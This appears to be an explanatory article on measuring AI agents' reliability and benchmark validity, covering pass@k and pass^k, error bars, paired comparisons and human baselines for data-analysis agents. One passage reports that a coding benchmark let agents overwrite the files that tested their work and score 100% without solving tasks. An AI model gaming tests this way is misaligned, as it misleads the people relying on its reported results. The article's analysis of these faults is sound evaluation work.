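An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with the same files, harness and grader. The model picks each token partly at random, and a small early difference can lead it to a different file or method. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied between runs when the temperature, which controls the randomness, was set to zero.

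### Three ways to count successes

When an agent attempts each task several times, testers can summarise the results in three ways. pass@1 is the average success rate of one attempt, pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share solved in all k. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the values for that task are

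pass@1 = *p*

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. It has to be calculated task by task, because two agents with the same average *p* can differ greatly on the other two measures. For example, Agent A might always solve the same 60% of tasks and always fail the rest, while Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
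|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

In practice *p* is unknown, so testers estimate it from *n* runs with *c* successes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual estimate for pass@k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k with a matching one:

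pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If an agent solves a task in three of five runs, there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to choose two of the runs. Three of these pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 (the share of pairs in which both runs succeed) is 30% and pass@2 (the share with at least one success) is 90%.

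### How consistent are current agents?

AA-AnalystAgent uses pass^5 as its main metric. It has 80 private questions about spreadsheets and documents, such as health spending reports and financial models. Each model runs in Stirrup with up to 100 turns and attempts every question five times. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reports 10,400 graded attempts by 26 models in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^5 at 54%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 50% and Claude Fable 5 at 49%.

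GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@1, at 66%, followed by Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both at 64%. But Gemini solved only 41% of the questions in every run, which put it ninth on that measure, and 81% in at least one run. Of the 80 questions, it solved 33 in every run, 32 in only some runs, and 15 in none. This is much closer to Agent A than to Agent B, since a 64% chance on every question would have given a pass^5 of only 11%.

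In the newer results on Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, a different model leads on each measure. By early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best pass^5 (62.5%), Inkling 2 Small the best pass@1 (71.3%) and Inkling 2 Mini the best pass@5 (91.3%). Inkling 2 Mini's pass^5 can't have been higher than the third-best score, 61.3%, so it gave both right and wrong answers to at least 24 of the 80 questions.

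Artificial Analysis found a similar split when it ran the 161 tasks of VIALS-AA, the version of the laboratory-image test in which agents can use code, three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% in all three runs, compared with 63% for Astra. The original VIALS benchmark averages its three runs, so its headline scores aren't comparable with these all-three-runs scores. Pass^3 and pass^5 scores aren't comparable either, because each extra run gives the agent another chance to fail.

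Leaderboards that save one run per task don't show how much results vary between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It solved 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five attempts. Consistency also depends on the kind of task. On the multi-stage analyses in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash was less reliable in the "stop" category than in the "go" category, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more reliable in "stop".

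### Which measure fits the work

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says it uses pass^5 because an analyst agent is only useful if people don't have to recheck its answers. This is a good reason to care about reliability, but it doesn't fully justify choosing pass^5 over other measures of it. Agent A's answers need checking too, because 40% of them are wrong and a user may not know which. If each agent is given five different tasks chosen at random, each has an 8% chance of getting all five right.

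Agent A's consistency helps most with recurring work. A firm that needs the same sales analysis every month could check Agent A's first few reports and then stop checking, which would be reckless with Agent B. Pass^k is therefore the right measure for recurring work that nobody will recheck, but it's only an approximation, because it repeats the task with identical files and next month's files will be different. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency under identical conditions and robustness to changed conditions as separate properties.

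Inconsistency can be useful to someone willing to pay for several runs. If Agent B gives two different answers to a question, the user knows that at least one is wrong. Taking the most common of five answers would raise Agent B's accuracy from 60% to at least 68%. Agent A's accuracy would stay at 60%, and repeated runs would not reveal which of its answers are wrong.

pass@k makes sense when correct answers are cheap to recognise. Finding a disputed charge among a thousand scanned invoices may take hours, but confirming it takes seconds, so one success in five attempts is enough. Adding up all the invoices is different, because checking the total may take as long as calculating it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best attempt. Their own experiment shows how much the oracle matters. One model solved 37.7% of programming problems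 with a single attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the tests chose the program, but only 44.5% when the choice was the program the model itself had rated most probable.

*BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work on business software, leaves out pass@k because its intended users don't want to retry until something works. A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On questions with four options, five random guesses include the right one 76% of the time.

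Developers also use the gap between pass@1 and pass@k to find solutions that a model can produce but doesn't produce reliably. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that further training could make these solutions more frequent, but warns that pass@k doesn't predict how well the model will do after that training.

### Three sources of uncertainty

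All of these scores would change if somebody repeated the test. Other tasks of the same kind might be easier or harder, the agent might happen to do better or worse in its runs, and the judge might grade the same work differently.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the first two sources. Let *V* be the variance of the agent's success probability between tasks, and *R* its average run-to-run variance on a single task. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

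(*V* + *R*/*K*) / *n*

More runs per task reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *V* is 1/12 and *R* is 1/6. On 80 tasks, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the score) would be 5.6 points with one run per task and 3.8 with five. Even with unlimited runs, it would not fall below 3.2 points. More tasks reduce both terms, but halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

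In the coding experiment, one agent solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error for a single run, including the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, is about 2.1 points. Variance is the square of these figures, so random variation between runs accounts for about half of the total and the choice of tasks for the rest.

Random judging errors act like extra run-to-run variation, and testers can measure them easily by grading the same files several times. But repeated grading won't reveal that a judge is always too strict or too lenient. pass^k is especially sensitive to wrongly failed answers. If a judge fails 1% of correct answers at random, an agent that is always right will lose about 5% of its tasks under pass^5. AA-AnalystAgent reduces this risk with a program that passes any answer equal to the reference value, whatever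 its model judge decides.

For a pass^5 of 54% on 80 questions, the standard error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 80) = 0.056, or 5.6 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 43% to 65%. This range includes the scores of the second and third models at launch and GPT-6.2 Astra's later 62.5%.

This calculation treats the 80 questions as independent, which may be optimistic. Both published example questions use the same California health spending reports, and an agent that misunderstands a file may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. It isn't clear how many AA-AnalystAgent questions share files.

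Counting one model's 400 attempts, five at each of 80 questions, as independent would be a bigger mistake. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's pass@1 of 64%, that would give a standard error of 2.4 points. The published figures imply that the true standard error is between 4 and 5 points, because five attempts at one question provide little information about the other 79. *SpatialBench* avoids the problem by averaging each task's three runs, then calculating the interval from the task averages.

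Some published uncertainty intervals don't account for the choice of tasks. BC-Bench bases its interval on how much the overall score varies between five runs of the same tasks. This interval is appropriate if only those tasks matter, but it is too narrow to support a claim about similar work.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

If two agents take the same test, much of the uncertainty about the choice of tasks affects both of them. An unusually hard set lowers both scores and may leave the gap between them almost unchanged. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each task first. The standard error of the average difference is

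SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B))

where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks. If the agents find the same tasks hard, ρ is positive and the error shrinks.

On MKA, the effect is large enough to change a conclusion. The separate 95% intervals for Gemini 4 Carbon (51.1% to 57.6%) and GPT-6 Astra (47.0% to 53.5%) overlap. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives an interval for the difference of about −0.5 to +8.7 points, so Carbon's lead could be chance. Singh and colleagues compared the models task by task instead and got narrower intervals:

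| Comparison on MKA | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 minus Gemini 4 Carbon | +2.22 | −0.94 to +5.49 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon minus Claude Opus 5.5 | +1.33 | −1.70 to +4.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon minus GPT-6 Astra | +4.10 | +1.00 to +7.11 |

Carbon's lead over Astra is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. An unpaired comparison would have needed about 450 tasks, rather than MKA's 200, to reach the same precision.

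Singh and colleagues conclude that the top three models are statistically indistinguishable. The intervals support this for first against second and for second against third, but the comparison between first and third is less clear. Fable leads Opus by 3.55 points, and an interval about as wide as the others would run from roughly 0.4 to 6.7, which excludes zero. This is weak evidence of a real difference, especially because it comes from the largest of three gaps.

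In MKA, each model was run only once per task, and Singh and colleagues caution that their intervals therefore leave out run-to-run variation. But the intervals probably do account for this variation as well as the choice of tasks, because under Miller's formula the spread of single-run scores across tasks already includes both *V* and *R*. A single run per task can't separate the two, though, or show which tasks a model would solve again.

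For a pass-or-fail measure such as pass^5, a paired comparison of two agents can be done by counting the tasks that only one of them solved. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't help show which is better. If the agents are equally good, each counted task is equally likely to favour either one. Five out of five would then favour the same agent 6% of the time, and six out of six 3% of the time. A lead of fewer than six tasks therefore can't pass the usual 5% significance threshold, however many tasks each agent alone solved.

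When AA-AnalystAgent launched, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.5 by three questions and Claude Fable 5 by four, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. Chance could just as easily explain Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra on VIALS-AA, which is 103 tasks to 101. The ten-question gap between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on AA-AnalystAgent is harder to judge from totals, because its significance depends on how many questions only one of the two models solved. If Opus alone solved 14 questions and Gemini alone solved 4, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If Opus alone solved 20 and Gemini alone solved 10, it would arise about 10% of the time.

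Long leaderboards also produce more false differences between models. There are 325 possible pairs among 26 models, so even if all the models were equally good, about 16 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

Combining repeated runs with paired comparison is the most effective way to detect small differences. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a test with 164 programming problems, where two typical models have to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single runs can distinguish them. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. This works because pairing removes most of the uncertainty about task difficulty, and averaging reduces the remaining random variation between runs.

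A pass^5 score loses part of this advantage because it reduces five results to a single yes or no, treating four successes the same as none. Publishing paired differences in pass@1 as well would allow Artificial Analysis to support much finer comparisons from the 10,400 attempts behind AA-AnalystAgent, without new runs.

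## From a score to a claim about analytic skill

Repeated runs and paired comparisons can show that one agent scores higher than another on a test, but not what the higher score means. The claim that an agent "analyses data better than most people" covers much more than the test's tasks. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its scores support such a claim.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, illustrate the idea with GSM8K, which they consider a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Treating a high score as evidence of logical reasoning requires further argument, because the problems also test reading and arithmetic.

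For data-analysis agents, the usual inference from score to skill has four premises:

1. A high score means that the agent's results were correct.
2. The agent reached those results through sound analysis.
3. The tasks represent the work that analysts do.
4. Success on the tasks carries over to new files and new users.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines conditions close to the first two. A benchmark has outcome validity if a pass from the grader means that the agent did the task. It has task validity if only an agent with the ability being tested can do the task. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven lacked outcome validity and seven lacked task validity.

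Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Their review stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish themselves, so it doesn't show how the benchmarks of 2026 would do on these measures.

### Does a high score mean correct results?

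An agent can sometimes pass without doing the task. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, let agents overwrite the files that tested their work, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything.

Such faults are serious, but researchers can find and repair them. In data-analysis benchmarks, known errors also seem to lower scores more often than raise them. When Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of BIRD questions, systems gained about twice as many points as they lost.

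*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 912 questions collected from online Excel forums. An agent edits a workbook, and a program compares the relevant cells with a reference answer. Shortcut (2025), a company that makes a spreadsheet agent, later worked with the SpreadsheetBench team to release the Verified set of 400 human-checked tasks.

GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reviews the 30 Verified tasks that the company's agent missed. The company judged 19 of the agent's answers defensible. It reran the other 11 tasks ten times each, and the agent failed all ten runs on only three of them. The company has a reason to be generous to its own agent, so fewer than 19 of the answers may be defensible.

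The first premise is therefore reasonable for tests with exact answers and audited keys. It is weaker for long reports, where a false statement does not lower the score if no criterion covers it.

### Right answers and sound analysis

AA-AnalystAgent marks only the final answer, so an agent gets credit for a correct answer whether it understood the data or made two errors that cancelled out. Using many tasks and repeated attempts limits how much random guessing can raise a score, but it doesn't expose a faulty method that happens to suit the test's files every time.

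Failed attempts show more about how agents work than scores do. Artificial Analysis sorted 1,567 failures by ten leading models into seven overlapping types. In 57% of the failures, the agent settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and defended it for the rest of the run.

The models also had different weaknesses:

- Kimi K3 misread specialist terms in 48% of its failures, compared with a median of 38% across the ten models.
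- Grok 4.5 misread terms in only 23% of its failures, but in 54% it replaced what the documents said with its own assumptions (the median was 43%).
- Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was below the median on both, but 51% of its failures involved errors in modelling, scaling or aggregation, and in 39% it skipped verification.

On DataSpace, by contrast, in 44% of Grok 4.5's audited failures the results were correct but the table had extra or missing columns. A list of failure causes therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

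The 57% figure also can't show that committing early is a bad habit, because Artificial Analysis classified only failures. An agent that commits just as early to the right interpretation gets the point. To test that, someone would have to measure how often successful runs also commit early.

*Walk Before You Run* (Yuan, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the database conference VLDB, tested whether models understand a workbook before they calculate anything. Each model had to describe the workbook in a fixed format, listing its tables, the meaning of the columns and the links between tables. A program compared each description with a reference. The workbooks came from a vitamin D study and from 12 tasks in DSBench, a benchmark built from data competitions.

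The models were better at reading visible tables than at working out how the data fit together. One football workbook had a grid of bonuses for pairs of teams. GPT-5.4 found the tables of matches and teams but missed that the grid was a third table, with one row for each pair.

Some of these errors may be differences of taste. In a workbook about vehicle depots, Claude Opus 4.6 merged two kinds of record into one table and reported one link where the reference had five, but an analyst might be able to work from the merged table. Grading the process requires its own answer key, which can be too narrow to accept workable alternatives like this one.

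Yuan and colleagues then checked whether a description improves the answers. The models answered the same questions with the files alone, with the files and their own description, and with the files and the reference description. Accuracy generally rose with better descriptions, although the individual cases they report are small:

| Task | Model | Files only | Own description | Reference description |
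|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial model (20 questions) | GPT-5.4 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Vehicle depots (9 questions) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Vehicle depots (9 questions) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Changes of one to three questions could easily be due to chance. Writing a description also makes a model spend longer on the files, and the experiment did not control for the number of tokens. The gain from the reference description is better evidence that misunderstanding the structure causes some failures, because the model is given that description instead of having to write it.

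The depot task also shows the opposite problem. With its own description, Claude calculated the right quantities for two questions but chose the wrong answer letters. The grader marked both wrong, although the analysis was sound.

A right answer reached by a wrong method should count if the user needs only that number, but not as evidence of analytic skill, because the same method may fail on next month's data. However, a grader who reads the agent's reasoning may penalise an unusual method that works, and Yuan and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer.

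A better way to test the method is to change the data. SpreadsheetBench has 2,729 spreadsheets for its 912 questions, about three per question, with different values in each. If a wrong method had a 20% chance of giving the right result on each file, independently of the others, it would pass all three only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The test works only if the agent submits one solution that runs on every file, and if the files differ enough to expose the error. The formula in MBABench that summed the wrong four quarters would pass on any number of files with nearly constant sales.

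### Whose work do the tasks represent?

*DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines 466 analysis questions from ModelOff, a financial-modelling contest in Excel, with 74 prediction tasks from Kaggle. The best agent tested on the analysis questions, GPT-4o in the AutoGen harness, solved 34.12%. Yuan and colleagues report that the ChatGPT agent OpenAI announced in 2025 solved 89.9%, compared with 64.1% for people.

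That is very fast progress on contest questions. How well it predicts progress on office work depends on how similar the two are. One challenge describes an election with 1,000 voters in nine districts and asks how many voters live in the Delta district. GPT-4o answered that every district had ten voters, because it counted the district's codes instead of its voters. An analyst could plausibly make that mistake at work.

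The introduction to the same challenge specifies how to count a party that a voter left unranked. A contest needs such rules so that everyone can reach the same answer, but they remove a choice that an analyst at work often has to make and defend.

The average score also depends heavily on the mix of contest years. GPT-4o in AutoGen averaged 34%, but it solved 67% of the questions from 2012, 62% of those from 2013, and only 13% to 18% in each year from 2014 to 2017. The 38 challenges contain only five images in total, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent can read photographs or scans.

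Some newer benchmarks take their tasks from real work. SpreadsheetBench, for example, uses questions from people who needed help with a spreadsheet. This is a good start, but realism can conflict with reliable grading. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, explains that the Verified set excludes tasks that were too ambiguous or too simple. Removing ambiguous tasks strengthens the first premise but weakens the third, because unclear requests are a normal part of the job.

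The scores of WPS AI, a spreadsheet agent from the Chinese company Kingsoft Office, suggest how large the effect could be:

| Test set | Tasks | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 400 checked forum questions | 98.25% (July 2026) |
| Full | All 912 forum questions | 73.46% (June 2026) |
| Version 2 | 321 business tasks | 50.86% (September 2026) |

The scores come from two Chinese news reports, the first from 紫牛新闻's *WPS Comate亮相2026 WAIC，行业首个“企业大脑”交付落地* (2026) and the second from 齐鲁晚报's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单，首次超越人类专家水平* (2026). The scores correspond to 393 of 400 tasks and 670 of 912. If the agent and the 400 tasks were the same in both tests, the agent solved only 277 of the 512 unverified tasks, or 54%. The July agent may have been better than the June one, and the answer key for unverified tasks is probably worse, so the agent's weakness on unclear requests could be much smaller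 than the gap between verified and unverified tasks.

The Version 2 score comes from 张 (2026), *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？*. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) calls the forum posts in the first version "semi-real" and replaces them with longer tasks, such as completing a financial model or repairing a broken workbook. The average task has 11.8 worksheets and requires changes to 593.5 cells.

The score is lower partly because the marking is stricter. Except in the chart tasks, one wrong cell fails the whole task. The tasks also seem hard. On the first leaderboard, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 34.89%, and it repaired only 12% of the broken workbooks.

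The leaderboard's percentages imply 97 template tasks, 100 financial models, 100 repairs and 24 charts. Ma and colleagues report on their website that 97 of the 321 tasks are synthetic and 224 are real. The two sets of counts match if the template tasks are the synthetic ones. In that case, Claude solved 53% of the synthetic tasks and 27% of the real ones.

In *Finch* (2026), which draws on real company workflows in finance and accounting, human graders passed a similarly low 38.4% of the workflows that GPT 5.1 Pro attempted. Stronger models have come out since, but these results are a good reason not to treat 98% on checked forum questions as a score for spreadsheet work in general.

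### What a single prompt leaves out

Most of these tests give the agent one clear request and accept one submission. The DSBench prompt for prediction tasks includes the sentence "Please don't ask me any questions." This makes sense in an automated test, where nobody can reply, but a good analyst who has to count "active customers" would ask whether that includes people who cancelled last week.

A benchmark could test how an agent handles an undefined term by leaving out a necessary definition and letting the agent ask a simulated client. The agent would get credit if it asked, or if it stated its assumption clearly and applied it correctly. It would get no credit for picking the most likely meaning without saying so, even if it guessed right.

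Analysts also help decide what to analyse. Yuan and colleagues cite interviews with 18 professional analysts, who checked the structure and quality of the data as part of every analysis, even when they already had a question. Tests of open-ended analysis exist but are harder to mark. *DAComp* (Lei, 2026) reports average scores below 40% on such tasks.

The tasks in *LongDS-Bench* run over many turns, in which the user may try a different assumption or return to an earlier version of the analysis, as real clients do. The best of five models averaged 48.45%, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 points from the early turns to the late ones. A single-prompt test corresponds to the early turns, where agents do best.

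Finally, an analyst sometimes has to report that the data can't answer the question. Jing and colleagues list declining to answer because no suitable data was found as an agent error. That is fair on DSBench, where every question has an answer, but a high score there is no evidence that the agent would decline to answer when it should.

Adding impossible tasks is not enough to fix this. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench were impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. For these tasks, the grader checked only that the agent had not changed the bookings. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o.

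Pairing the tasks would be more informative. The agent could get the same question twice, once with the necessary column in the file and once without it, and earn the point only by answering the first version and declining the second. An agent that always declines or always guesses would score zero.

Despite these omissions, a single-prompt test can support the narrower claim that an agent answers well-specified questions about the files it receives. Many people would find such an agent useful, as long as somebody else specifies the questions well.

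### New files and new users

Developers can raise a score in ways that help only on the test. Sigurðarson's company, GRID, ran SpreadsheetBench for over six months while building its agent, and the score rose from around 75% to about 90%. Some of that work would help any user. For example, early runs exposed faults in how the software saved Excel files, which may have caused 10 to 15% of the failures.

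Other gains may not transfer. Sigurðarson notes that some tasks have several valid solutions, so an agent that reliably gives the expected one may just fit the benchmark's conventions. GRID's customers also needed pivot tables and charts more than a higher score, and the company shifted its effort to those features.

Private questions and changed data protect against some of this. Another check is to compare results across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two standards from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and the results should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If analytic skill is one general ability, a model that leads on one data-analysis test should usually do well on others.

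There is little evidence on whether data-analysis agents that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, because benchmarks often test different models. The main results for MKA and DataSpace, for example, have no model in common. Version 2 of SpreadsheetBench does allow a comparison between types of task. DeepSeek-V3.2 came last of eight models on financial modelling, with 7%, but second on repairs, with 10%. The repair scores are too close together for second place to mean much. The financial modelling score is more informative, because GLM-5.0 scored 22% there despite being only slightly ahead overall.

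The most direct evidence for the fourth premise would come from scoring agents on a benchmark and then on assignments from people who did not help build it. A firm can do this on a small scale with its own past work, if it has answers it trusts.

### Comparisons with people

Companies often interpret scores by comparing them with a human baseline. Bean and colleagues found one in 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. A baseline is only as informative as its conditions, and people and agents often work under very different ones:

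| Test | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| DSBench, analysis | Annotators on 10 of the 38 challenges, averaging 18.5 minutes per question | All 466 questions |
| DSBench, prediction | Contestants' code from 22 of the 74 competitions | All 74 competitions |
| AgentDS | 29 teams with any AI tools, 10 days and up to 100 submissions per challenge | 10 minutes per challenge for coding agents |

For the analysis questions, Jing and colleagues don't say how many annotators there were or what their profession was. It is also unclear how many questions people answered. The agents' scores on the ten sampled challenges are all multiples of 1/104, so the sample had 104 questions. The human score of 64.06% doesn't fit that total but matches 41 out of 64, so people may have answered only some of the questions.

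With 64 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 76%. ChatGPT agent's 89.9% is well above that range, so it very probably outperforms those annotators on questions of this kind. This baseline can't show whether the agent outperforms professional financial modellers.

The human baseline for prediction tasks has another flaw. Its success rate, where success means producing a valid set of predictions, had to be 100% because Jing and colleagues kept only contestants' code that still ran.

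In June 2026, 齐鲁晚报 reported that WPS AI had scored 73.46% on the full SpreadsheetBench set, passing the level of human experts for the first time. The benchmark's website did not confirm this in late June, when it still listed 70.48%, the score Google announced for Gemini in Sheets, as the highest on the full set. The website may have been slow to add the new result.

Google described its score of 70.48% as near human expert ability. If both descriptions are right, the human reference lies between 70.48% and 73.46%, so WPS AI's lead over it is less than three points, or at most 27 tasks. A gap that small could be due to chance. Sigurðarson found that 12 of 100 tasks changed between pass and fail over five runs of the same agent, and the human score must also be uncertain. 紫牛新闻 repeats the claim without giving the human score or explaining who the experts were.

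Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, compared agents with people more directly. They held a competition with 17 prediction challenges in six industries, and 80 people in 29 teams took part. Each challenge had a main table and additional files, such as images, PDFs or clinical notes. Afterwards, they ran three coding agents on the same challenges, all using Claude Opus 4.7.

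The best agent, MorphMind, scored 0.510 and would have come 9th. Claude Code scored 0.458 and would have come 10th. The winning team scored 0.860 and the median team 0.156.

These numbers need some care, because the score depends on rank. If *n* teams enter a challenge, the team in place *r* gets

*q* = (*n* + 1 − *r*) / *n*

and a team that doesn't enter gets 0. The average among teams that do enter is (*n* + 1)/2*n*, just over 0.5. MorphMind was therefore about average among the teams that attempted each challenge. It would have placed 9th overall largely because many teams skipped challenges, which also explains the very low median.

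The time limits favour the human teams. An agent had less than three hours in total for the 17 challenges, while a team had ten days and could use the score from each submission to improve the next. The data design also favours the teams, since Luo and colleagues checked that standard methods did poorly when applied to the main table alone. Like the choice of requests in GDP.xlsx, this design makes the test more demanding but less representative of ordinary work.

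Participants' reports suggest that people added outside knowledge and judgement. In the healthcare challenges, some teams compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges that were not in the data. Others chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because they suspected the top-scoring one was overfitted. The agents tended to use standard methods on the main table and made poor use of the images, while people recognised when the images mattered and ran specialised vision models on them.

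Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. Their results support the comparison with AI alone, since the best teams clearly beat the agents under these conditions. They provide no evidence that people do better with AI than without it, because every team was free to use AI and the competition had no group of people working without it. Testing the whole claim would take three groups with the same deadline and number of submissions: people without AI, agents alone, and people working with agents.
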